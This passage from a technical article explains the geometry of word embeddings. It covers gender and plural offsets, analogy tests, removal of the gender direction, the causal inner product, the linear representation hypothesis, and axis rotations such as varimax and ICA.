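| All invertible linear maps and shifts | Equality of offsets, straight lines, number of dimensions |

A claim is stronger if it stays true under more changes to the embedding. The claim that the two gender offsets are equal holds under all three sets of changes. The claim that the gender and number directions are at right angles fails under the largest set, because the shear changes the angle between them. The claim that unit 2 encodes number fails even under the smallest set, because that set includes rotations.

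Researchers are not entirely free to choose the set, because a claim about what a network computes must hold under any change that the architecture allows and that never affects the output. Yao and colleagues give an example from transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer calculates how much attention one word gives another from the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. As with words and contexts, applying A to the queries and A⁻ᵀ to the keys does not affect the output. It can change the angle between two keys, so that angle is not a property of what the model computes. A memory-saving method called KeyDiff uses these angles to select which keys to discard, so it could discard different keys in two models that compute the same function. Many models also encode word positions by rotating queries and keys, which restricts the permitted changes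 but does not fix the angles.

The same reasoning applies to probes and steering vectors. A computer stores both as lists of equal length, but they are different kinds of object because they change differently when the embedding is transformed. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that is consistent with every invertible transformation is the one that turns every probe into zero. A useful conversion therefore requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

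Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular network, whose units and angles are facts about it, but they say these are facts about the network and its training together. Before generalising such a fact, researchers should check that it holds across several training runs. That seems a reasonable standard for single units too. A label for one unit can be correct and useful, but the dot-product objective gives no reason to expect a unit with that label in another run.

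### Choosing the angles with a causal inner product

If the objective does not determine the angles, researchers can choose them by another principle. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes one for the last step of a language model. In that step, the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each possible next word, and it gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ). This again depends on a dot product, so the model's predictions do not determine the angles between word vectors.

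Their principle is that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of male or female with English or French. A rule that defines lengths and angles is called an inner product, and they call one that satisfies this principle a causal inner product. They assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads them to the formula

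⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. It is not the only formula that fits. One free number per dimension remains, and they set all of these to 1 without a principled reason.

Under the formula, the gender and number directions in the sheared code are at right angles again. The covariance matrix of the code's four words has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The gender direction (1, 0) and the number direction (1, 1) have an ordinary dot product of 1, but their causal inner product is 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse matrix also gives (1, −1), the direction used to read gender from words.

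For the text vector λ, the roles are reversed. The offset "queen" minus "king" can be used to read from λ whether the model predicts a female word, and multiplying the offset by the inverse covariance gives a vector that makes female words more likely when added to λ. Park and colleagues tested this in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. When they added the gender vector to λ for the text "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In a set of similar texts, adding the vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but had little effect on the likelihood of "King" relative to "king".

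They also compared the directions of 27 concepts, such as plural, past tense and French versus Spanish. Under the causal inner product, most pairs were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts such as different verb forms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even random vectors are nearly at right angles in high-dimensional spaces, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The causal inner product can add to this effect, because using it is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, or rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. The steering results are more convincing, since we would not expect a random vector to promote "queen". Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer, so it does not justify claims about earlier ones.

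*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) also points out that steering can preserve the balance between "King" and "king" while making unrelated words more likely. The paper's new method takes many small steps and recalculates the covariance at each one, weighting every word by its current probability. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, this disturbed unrelated predictions less than adding the probe vector directly. The best angles for steering therefore seem to depend on the text, and a single covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary is at best an approximation.

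Even the correct angles between word vectors would not determine the axes, because applying any rotation to the whitened vectors leaves all causal inner products unchanged. Choosing one rotation requires a further criterion, such as how sparse the resulting coordinates are.

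## Gender and plural directions in word embeddings

Researchers can find an interpretable direction without choosing new axes for the whole space. They take pairs of words that differ in one property, such as "car" and "cars", and use the offset between the vectors in each pair to estimate the property's direction. This works well for some properties and poorly for others. Even when it works, the embedding may encode the same property along other directions.

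### The 2013 experiments

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and carries along a summary of what came before. They trained it to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news and gave it no information about grammar or meaning. Even so, the offset between a singular noun and its plural was similar for different nouns:

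apple − apples ≈ car − cars ≈ family − families

Gender behaved the same way. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen".

To measure how regular the offsets were, they used analogy questions such as "year is to years as law is to what?" For a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", their procedure has three steps:

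1. Scale the vectors of a, b and c to length one.
2. Compute y = b − a + c, which adds the offset of the first pair to the third word.
3. Answer with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to y.

The test set contains 8,000 questions generated from frequent words in newspaper text. Of these, 2,000 covered noun plurals and possessives such as "city's", and the other 6,000 covered forms of adjectives and verbs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

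| Numbers per vector | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.3 | 5.2 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| 320 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| 640 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 54.8 | 34.7 |
| 1,600 (several systems combined) | 23.9 | 29.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 |

The overall score of 39.6% is far above chance, since a random guess among 82,000 words is almost never right. Latent semantic analysis, the older embedding method, scored at most 16.5% after training on the same text. But the best vectors still failed on about 70% of the noun questions, so the offsets were similar across word pairs but not identical.

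An embedding can have a good plural direction despite a low score. The test counts an answer as correct only if one particular word ranks above every other word in the vocabulary, but separating plurals from singulars requires only a threshold on each word's projection onto the plural direction. The offsets of two nouns can differ a lot and still both point towards the plural side.

Mikolov and colleagues also tested relations of meaning, judging how well a pair such as "dish" and "bowl" fits the relation between "clothing" and "shirt". Across 69 relations, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.275 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.230 for the best earlier system. Even so, the offsets captured these relations only weakly.

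### Directions from seed pairs

A single offset contains everything that distinguishes two words. "Queen" minus "king", for example, may partly reflect the rock band. Researchers therefore average the offsets of several pairs, known as seed pairs. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, describe the standard method. With m pairs of words p and n from opposite ends of a scale, the direction is

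d = [(p₁ − n₁) + … + (pₘ − nₘ)] / m

and the score of any word is its projection onto d. If two pairs have the offsets (3, 5) and (3, 3), for instance, their average is (3, 4). The second number was too high in one pair and too low in the other, and the two errors cancel.

A typical example is a danger direction, which runs from the seed words "safe", "harmless" and "calm" to "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening". Projecting animal names onto it ranks the animals by how dangerous they are. Social scientists have used the same method with directions for wealth, gender and race, and found that the order of sports such as golf and boxing along these directions matches cultural stereotypes.

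The result depends on the choice of seed words. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed this in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, using a common test that compares words by cosine similarity. The test rated "door" as more male than "curtain" when the seed words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both differences were highly significant by the test's standard. Their own measure projects words onto the first principal component of the seed pairs' offsets, which is the line that best fits all the offsets.

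One way to check seeds is to leave each one out in turn and see whether it still lands at the correct end of the direction that the others define. Erk and Apidianaki instead correct the direction with human ratings. If people gave word wᵢ the rating yᵢ, they look for the direction f and the constants c and b that minimise

sum of (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)² over all rated words

They also favor directions close to the seed-based ones. The seeds alone had placed "tights" and "stockings" too high on a wealth scale for clothes and overestimated the size of bees and ants, and the ratings corrected both errors. The gains were largest where the seeds had worked badly.

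A direction fitted to ratings can overfit. Most of the rated categories contain about 50 words, and one of the embeddings has 300 dimensions, so some direction will fit almost any list of 50 ratings perfectly, even a random one. Checking whether a direction is real therefore requires words that were not used to fit it, so Erk and Apidianaki test on held-out words.

### Why different pairs share an offset

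Word2vec's dot products approximate the PMI of word and context minus a constant, as Levy and Goldberg proved. When one word's vector is subtracted from another's, the constant and the overall frequency of the context word c both cancel, which leaves

(a − b) · c ≈ log [p(c | a) / p(c | b)]

Here p(c | a) is the probability of finding c near a. The offset therefore measures, for every context word c, how much more often c occurs near a than near b.

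Suppose "she" is eight times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and also eight times as likely near "woman" as near "man". The offsets queen − king and woman − man then both have a dot product of log 8, or about 2.1, with the vector for "she". "Crown" is far more common near "king" and "queen" than near "man" and "woman", but if it is equally likely near both words in each pair, both ratios are 1 and both dot products are 0. If the ratios match for every context word, and the context vectors span the whole space, the two offsets must be identical.

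This argument explains the embedding by matching ratios in the text, but it does not explain why those ratios should match. It applies to methods that approximate a PMI table, such as word2vec, but does not directly cover the recurrent network of 2013.

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) sought to explain why vector arithmetic solves analogies by using paraphrases. They define "king" as a paraphrase of the set {man, royal} if the same words tend to surround "king" as surround "man" and "royal" when those two occur together. The king and queen analogy requires {king, woman} to paraphrase {man, queen}. They proved that the difference between "queen" and "king" − "man" + "woman" is the sum of a paraphrase error and several terms for statistical dependence within each set. They also criticised earlier explanations for unrealistic assumptions, such as that all words are equally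 frequent.

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) found that the paraphrases do not exist in practice. Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia text with a context window of five words. Only 16% of the word sets that the explanation needs, such as {king, woman}, occurred together in a window, yet the embedding did about as well on analogies as expected. For the sets that did occur, they ranked 100 million word pairs by how well each paraphrased the set. The pair from the analogy had an average rank between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation, so many unrelated pairs were better paraphrases.

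Allen and Hospedales's equation still holds, but the paraphrase error does not explain under what conditions the gap is small. In the sum of all the error terms, the probabilities of three words occurring together cancel and only the probabilities for pairs of words remain, as expected, since word2vec trains only on pairs.

A newer explanation uses pairs from the start. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as female or royal, and assume that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. How often words i and j occur together, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor for each of the d attributes:

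p(i, j) / [p(i) p(j)] = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

In the simplest case, a factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. If s = 0.5 for gender, the gender factor for "she" is 1.5 with "queen" and 0.5 with "king". The other factors are the same for "queen" and "king" and cancel, so the overall ratio is 3. The ratio for "she" with "woman" and "man" is also 3, because the other factors cancel there too. The two ratios match because the attributes are independent.

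Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Embeddings built from these logarithms satisfy the analogies exactly, and in simulations with eight attributes, eight dimensions were enough for a perfect score. Embeddings built from the raw ratios did worse, both in the simulations and when Korchinski and colleagues used Wikipedia text. The result also held when they added noise and when they randomly removed 85% of the possible words from the vocabulary. The removal matters because real languages have no word for most combinations of attributes.

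The theory also explains the strange earlier finding that gender analogies survive even when every co-occurrence of a male word with its female counterpart is deleted. With eight binary attributes there are 256 words, and each has only one counterpart that differs in gender alone. The deletion therefore changes only one of each word's 256 entries, and the other 255 still carry the gender pattern. On Wikipedia text, the deletion also reduced the scores only slightly.

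Independence is a strong assumption, and it comes close to presupposing that words are compositions of features. But it is an assumption about text, so researchers can check it without looking at any embedding. Korchinski and colleagues admit that words with several meanings, such as "bank", do not fit it well.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to continuous attributes such as the time of year, which produce circles and other curves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends it to general and specific terms, such as "animal" and "dog". A parallelogram, the shape that four words form when two offsets are equal, can also arise for geometric reasons alone. According to *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*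 (2026), a code that records two yes-or-no features of four things exactly, in as few dimensions as possible, must place them at the corners of a parallelogram. Trained embeddings are not exact in this sense, so co-occurrence is still needed to explain their analogies.

### What analogy scores measure

An embedding can score well on the standard analogy test even if it has no common direction. One reason is that researchers usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. Ethayarajh (2019) writes in *Rotate King to get Queen* that the answer to "king" − "man" + "woman" should be "queen" if one excludes those three words. Mikolov and colleagues do not mention this step when they describe the procedure.

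An invented example shows how much the exclusion can matter. Suppose "woman" minus "man" is (1, 0) and "queen" minus "king" is (0, 2), so the two offsets are at right angles, and every other word is at least 4 away from "king". Adding (1, 0) to "king" gives a point whose nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1. If the test excludes "king", the nearest word is "queen", at a distance of about 2.2. The test counts this answer as correct, although the result only shows that "queen" is close to "king".

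Fournier and Dunbar list three properties that the test mixes together: whether the offsets are parallel, how similar the words within a pair are, and whether whole groups of words, such as royal titles and ordinary words for people, occupy separate regions. In earlier work with Emmanuel Dupoux, they measured the offsets separately and found that those of pairs with the same relation were more parallel than those of mismatched pairs. The effect was weak, however, and the offsets were typically closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

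Averaging can recover a plural direction even when the offsets share only a weak common component. Suppose each offset is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 2, with all these vectors at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity of any two offsets is then 1/5. In the average of 100 offsets, the shared part still has length 1, but the individual parts average to a vector of length 0.2, so the result points almost exactly in the shared direction.

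Analogy scores also depend on the questions in the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe embeddings reportedly achieved 75% on one analogy test but less than 30% on BATS, a larger one. An analogy score is therefore weak evidence of an embedding's overall quality, and results for one relation do not generalize to others.

Parallelograms may still partly describe how people understand analogies. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) describes a single transformation of all GloVe vectors, trained on 123,454 analogies to make the parallelograms more exact. The transformed vectors predicted the answers of both people and language models better than the original vectors did, although the training data excluded the word pairs in those answers.

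### Relations that do not fit a single offset

A single offset cannot represent some relations, such as that between opposites. If adding b turned every word into its opposite, "cold" would equal "hot" + b and "hot" would equal "cold" + b, so b would have to be zero and the two words would have the same vector. A reflection can swap the two words while keeping their vectors distinct.

Ethayarajh compared offsets with rotations and reflections, and with general linear maps, as ways to turn one word's vector into another's. These transformations don't choose new axes for the space. The table shows the accuracy for some of the 14 relations in the test.

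| Relation | Offset | Rotation or reflection | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common countries and their capitals | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Noun plurals | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.919 |
| Family (such as male and female relatives) | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| Plural verbs | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.733 |
| Opposites | 0.517 | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| Cities and their states | 0.926 | 0.529 | 0.897 |
| Currencies | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.467 |
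| Average of all 14 | 0.782 | 0.761 | 0.798 |

Offsets work well for plurals and gender. Currencies are among the worst relations for offsets, and no other transformation works well on them either. Rotations score higher than offsets on opposites and plural verbs, but judging by the scores, these categories probably contain only about 30 word pairs each, so the difference is about three words.

To avoid overfitting to the word pairs, Ethayarajh added the average offset to each of 2,000 random words and looked for the rotation that came closest to reproducing the results. The rotations therefore approximate the offsets. Their success shows that a relation can be described by something other than an offset, but not that the embedding encodes opposites as a rotation. Ethayarajh also computed the average offset from the same pairs used in the test, so all the scores are probably higher than they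 would be for new words.

Freenor and Alvarez (2025) later applied rotations to whole sentences in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*. Many sentence embeddings have a fixed length and so lie on a sphere, and they treat negation as a movement along its surface. They rotate each original sentence's embedding to a common reference point, average the movements that lead to the negated versions, and rotate the average back to the starting point of a new sentence. Across three models and seven languages, the predicted vector had a mean cosine similarity of 0.788 with the embedding of the negated sentence. This number is hard to judge on its own because a sentence and its negation often already have similar embeddings.

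A relation can also show up in how words are arranged, even when word pairs share almost no common direction. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, studied temperature in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They computed vectors for 18 expressions for water, such as "icy water" and "steam", and for 131 temperatures in degrees Celsius, then took the offsets from colder to warmer within each group. Corresponding offsets, such as "icy water" to "boiling water" and 1 °C to 100 °C, had an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so they were nearly at right angles. They would have been parallel if "warmer" had a single direction.

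Yet when two offsets among the water words resembled each other, the corresponding offsets among the temperatures tended to as well. The rank correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels. They also found matching patterns for metaphors, such as describing arguments as warfare. These comparisons are between distant subjects, whereas the singular and plural of a noun have the same subject. The failure to find a shared direction for "warmer" is therefore not evidence against the plural direction, but it does show that a network can encode a relation without a shared direction.

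### Removing the gender direction

If an embedding encoded gender along only one direction, removing that direction would remove gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this in 2016, after finding that a word2vec embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They computed a gender direction g of length one from ten pairs of words. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they then subtracted its projection:

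w′ = w − (w · g) g

The new vector w′ has zero projection onto g, so "nurse" no longer scores as more female than "captain" along this direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained after the removal. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, measured by projection onto "he" minus "she". A standard clustering algorithm, run without labels, divided the 1,000 altered vectors into two groups that matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it identified the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before.

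The reason is that removing one direction hardly changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The words in these tests were the most gendered ones in the vocabulary, so gender would presumably be harder to recover for a typical word.

The clustering result implies that the embedding had at least one more gender direction. The algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two cluster centres, which is equivalent to thresholding the word's projection onto the line between them. The altered vectors have no component along g, the direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues removed, so this line is perpendicular to g.

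Gonen and Goldberg also examined a GloVe embedding that Zhao and colleagues had trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in a single unit, the last number of each vector. With that number removed, clustering still recovered the words' gender leanings with 85.6% accuracy, and the classifier reached 96.5%, which shows that a unit reserved for a property during training need not hold all the information about it.

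Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing all the offsets of a chosen set of word pairs is equivalent to training on text without bias with respect to those pairs, provided the embedding reproduces its co-occurrence table perfectly. The proof covers only the chosen pairs, so removing "woman" minus "man" guarantees nothing about "policewoman" and "policeman", whose offset may point in another direction. It also requires removing every direction that the offsets span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed only the main one.

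In 2020, researchers responded with iterative nullspace projection, which removes gender directions one after another. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats these steps until no linear classifier does much better than guessing. If the second classifier can still predict gender, the first direction did not contain all the gender information.

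This procedure targets only linear readouts. Suppose male words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and female words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No direction separates them, but multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every male word and −1 for every female word. A network that uses the embedding could compute something similar, and so could still recover gender after every gender direction has been removed.

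A gender direction is therefore best understood as one way to measure a word's association with gender, possibly among several, and not as the sole cause of that association. The direction researchers find depends on whether they start from pronouns, family terms or occupation names, and on whether they want to detect gender or change it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Gender and plural offsets are an early example of what researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known form, from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their internal vectors. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, such as linear probing or adding steering vectors.

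A related version concerns whole vectors instead of pairs. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace it back to the "man" and "woman" offsets and describe each vector as a weighted sum of a few attribute directions:

vector for x ≈ c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + cₖDₖ

In this version, "queen" would be roughly a "female" vector plus a "royal" vector plus a few others. The offsets are equal if each attribute has the same weight in every word, because subtracting "king" from "queen" then leaves only the difference in gender. If the weights vary from word to word, the offsets can differ in length even though they are parallel.

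Lee and colleagues ask whether the hypothesis is falsifiable. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, is falsifiable, and several studies have found counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store a word's position in concentric layers. No counterexample can refute the weak version, which covers only some features, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. Evidence from one model also does not settle the question for other models.

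Whether a linear probe can find a feature may depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained a small language model on moves in the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its internal vectors. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, although both descriptions refer to the same board. Testing only the first pair of labels might have led them to conclude that the representation was not linear.

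Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim should specify the model, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs. A feature y(x) then has a linear representation if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average loss of W v(x) + b as a prediction of y(x) ≤ ε

where v(x) is the network's vector for the input x and ε is the largest acceptable error. A claim of this kind can fail, provided researchers choose ε in advance. It also allows for several readouts, since it requires only that some W exists. If the inputs are the 1,000 strongly gendered words and the acceptable error rate is 10%, then gender had a linear representation in the word2vec embedding both before and after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed their gender direction.

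A feature can be readable from a network's vectors without the network using it. Testing whether the network uses the feature requires changing the vector and checking whether the output changes accordingly, as Park and colleagues did in their steering experiment with "king" and "queen".

Small models make it easier to study how a network might use an offset. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on invented facts about two groups of entities with the same internal relations. The models first memorised the facts, then learned to combine them, and only later learned to name an entity's counterpart in the other group. By then, the embeddings of the two groups had lined up, and the models found the counterpart by adding roughly the same vector to every entity. They never learned to do this when the training data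 had too few kinds of relations or the penalty on large weights was too strong. Minegishi and colleagues found similar signs of alignment in pretrained language models, where the alignment develops from layer to layer.

Researchers still cannot predict which features will have a linear representation in a given model. Word frequency seems to matter. In two language models, a linear map captured relations whose words often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. This fits the idea that co-occurrence produces the offsets, but Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency is a cause and, if so, whether it is the only one.

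## Choosing a rotation that makes the axes readable

Word2vec's objective does not favour any set of axes, so researchers can rotate an embedding to axes that are easier to read. Some methods use words that people have labelled to look for an axis that separates the labels. Others use no labels and look for axes along which the words have an unusual distribution.

### Rotating a labelled property onto an axis

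*Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (Rothe, Ebert and Schütze, 2016) introduced Densifier, which learns a rotation that concentrates one property, such as how positive or how concrete a word is, in a small group of axes. The group was about 100 times smaller than the full embedding but lost no information on a standard sentiment test.

Densifier compares pairs of labelled words. It looks for a direction along which words with different labels are far apart and words with the same label are close together. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, changed one detail, squaring the distances, and called the result DensRay. If d is the offset between the two words in a pair, DensRay looks for the direction q of length one that maximises

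α₁ × sum of (q · d)² over pairs with different labels − α₂ × sum of (q · d)² over pairs with the same label

The weights α₁ and α₂ can turn the two sums into averages. Squaring the distances makes an exact solution possible, because the whole expression equals qᵀAq for the symmetric matrix

A = α₁ × sum of ddᵀ over pairs with different labels − α₂ × sum of ddᵀ over pairs with the same label

The best q is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that A only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are at right angles to one another, so together they form a complete rotation.

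In the rotated code from earlier, "man" is at (0.2, −1.4), "woman" at (1.4, 0.2), "men" at (−1.4, −0.2) and "women" at (−0.2, 1.4). If we label these words by gender and use averages in place of the two sums, A has the rows (0.16, 2.88) and (2.88, 1.84). Its eigenvectors are (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 4, and (−0.8, 0.6), with eigenvalue −2. DensRay gives the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, (0.6, 0.8), which is the same gender direction that the offsets gave.

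Dufter and Schütze compared DensRay with Densifier on lexicon induction, which means fitting an axis to some labelled words and using it to rank others. Seven of the eight tasks were about sentiment, in five languages, and one was about concreteness in English. The rankings' average correlation with the correct ones was 0.581 for DensRay and 0.580 for Densifier, but Densifier was less reliable. It learns in small steps and has to restore its axes to right angles during training. At some training set sizes, its score dropped sharply on at least one of the 40 random training sets.

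A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, did better than both, averaging 0.618. The direction perpendicular to its decision boundary is the readable axis, but the classifier leaves the other axes arbitrary.

When Dufter and Schütze removed DensRay's gender axis, occupation names became more equally similar to "man" and "woman". The largest gap between the two similarities fell from 0.23 (for "actress") to 0.11 (for "lawyer"). Some gender information remained, as Gonen and Goldberg would have predicted.

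### Why principal components usually miss the features

Supervised methods find only properties for which someone has labels, but principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It picks the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that one, and so on. The result depends only on variances and correlations.

In the four-word code, gender and number are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. Every direction therefore has variance 1, and PCA does not favor any rotation. When the variance differs between directions, PCA does pick out a rotation, but often the wrong one. In the sheared code, where the gender direction is (1, 0) and the number direction is (1, 1), the first principal component is about (0.85, 0.53), which lies between the two. PCA finds the features only if they are uncorrelated, have clearly different variances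 and have directions at right angles to each other.

### Varimax and the trouble with Gaussian features

Psychologists met the same problem when they analysed test scores. PCA might reduce students' answers on an exam to two dimensions, but neither dimension necessarily matches a recognisable ability. The usual remedy is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It rotates the components to maximise the sum of the fourth powers of all coordinates, which favours a few large values and many near zero. Afterwards, one axis might represent linguistic ability and the other mathematical ability.

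Statisticians objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits the data equally well. A later statistician raised the same objection, asking "how on Earth can we interpret them?", as quoted in Rohe and Zeng's *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020).

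Their answer is that the factors need not be Gaussian. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. With any other distribution, the data contain some evidence about the axes. Varimax uses one kind of evidence, the kurtosis, which for a variable x with mean zero is

κ = average of x⁴ / (average of x²)²

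Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers independent factors, up to their order and sign, if each has a kurtosis (κ) above 3, the value for a Gaussian. A factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time always meets this condition, so varimax suits sparse features.

Varimax would make the four-word code unreadable. Each word is either male or female, and the values −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of only 1, so varimax would rotate the code by 45 degrees, to the sparser version described earlier.

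A kurtosis κ close to 3 also makes the rotation hard to estimate. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a formula for a sample size that is enough to recover the rotation, and part of it grows as 1/(κ − 3)². Halving the distance between κ and 3 can therefore quadruple that sample size.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where it can separate the voices of several people speaking in one room. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, much as each unit in an embedding may hold a mixture of features. ICA assumes that the features are statistically independent and that the embedding is a linear mixture of them. It then works in two steps:

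1. Centre and whiten the vectors, so that every direction has variance 1.
2. Find the rotation whose axes have the least Gaussian distributions.

Whitening puts the directions of independent features at right angles, as the causal inner product did for the sheared code. This leaves only a rotation to find, which variances and correlations cannot determine because every rotation of whitened data is also white.

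The second step relies on the central limit theorem, according to which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. A mixture of features therefore usually looks more Gaussian than the features themselves. If independent features with variance 1 have kurtoses κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and a direction of length one mixes them with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the mixture satisfies

κ − 3 = a₁⁴(κ₁ − 3) + a₂⁴(κ₂ − 3) + …

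In the four-word code, κ is 1 along the gender and number axes, 1.92 along the axes of the rotated code and 2 at 45 degrees. ICA selects the axes whose κ is farthest from 3, whether above or below, so it finds gender and number, which varimax fails to do. The difference in κ between feature axes and mixed directions is far larger in high dimensions. If 300 features each have a κ of 33, a direction that mixes them equally has a κ of only 3.1.

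ICA cannot determine the order or sign of the axes, so "female" may correspond to a high or a low value. It also cannot separate two Gaussian features, because all rotations of them look the same. It can still find non-Gaussian features.

Dependence between features is a more practical worry. Suppose one feature runs from cold to hot and another from quiet to loud, and each word has only one of them. "Hot" is (1, 0), "cold" is (−1, 0), "loud" is (0, 1) and "quiet" is (0, −1). The features are uncorrelated but not independent, because a word with a temperature never has a volume. ICA would choose the diagonals as its axes, one of which has "hot" and "loud" at one end and "cold" and "quiet" at the other. More data would not correct this, since the diagonals are independent. Many properties of words exclude one another, so the axes ICA finds may not be the features.

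The method also favours rare features. A yes-or-no property that 1% of words share has a κ of about 98, but one that 21% share has a κ of almost exactly 3, so it cannot be distinguished from a Gaussian by kurtosis. This may make broad grammatical classes harder to find than narrow topics.

### What ICA finds in word embeddings

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding. Many axes had an obvious theme. "Dishes", "meat" and "noodles" scored high on one axis, and "cars" and "ferrari" scored high on another. "Ferrari" also scored high on an axis for Italian things, so the car and Italian axes together roughly described the word.

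To score the axes, they took the top five words on each and added an intruder, a word that scored low on that axis but high on another. They divided the average distance from the intruder to the top words by the average distance among the top words. A ratio near 1 means the intruder does not stand out. They also set all but the ten largest coordinates of each word to zero and measured how often the correct answer to an analogy question was among the top ten candidates.

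| Axes of the whitened embedding | Intruder ratio | Noun plurals, 10 coordinates | All 14 relations, 10 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened without further rotation | 1.04 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

All four versions are rotations of one another, so they contain the same information. With all 300 coordinates, each scores 0.78 on plurals and 0.54 overall. The differences in the table come entirely from the choice of axes. The intruder ratio is a limited test of readability because it measures only how close together the top words are in the embedding and involves no human reader.

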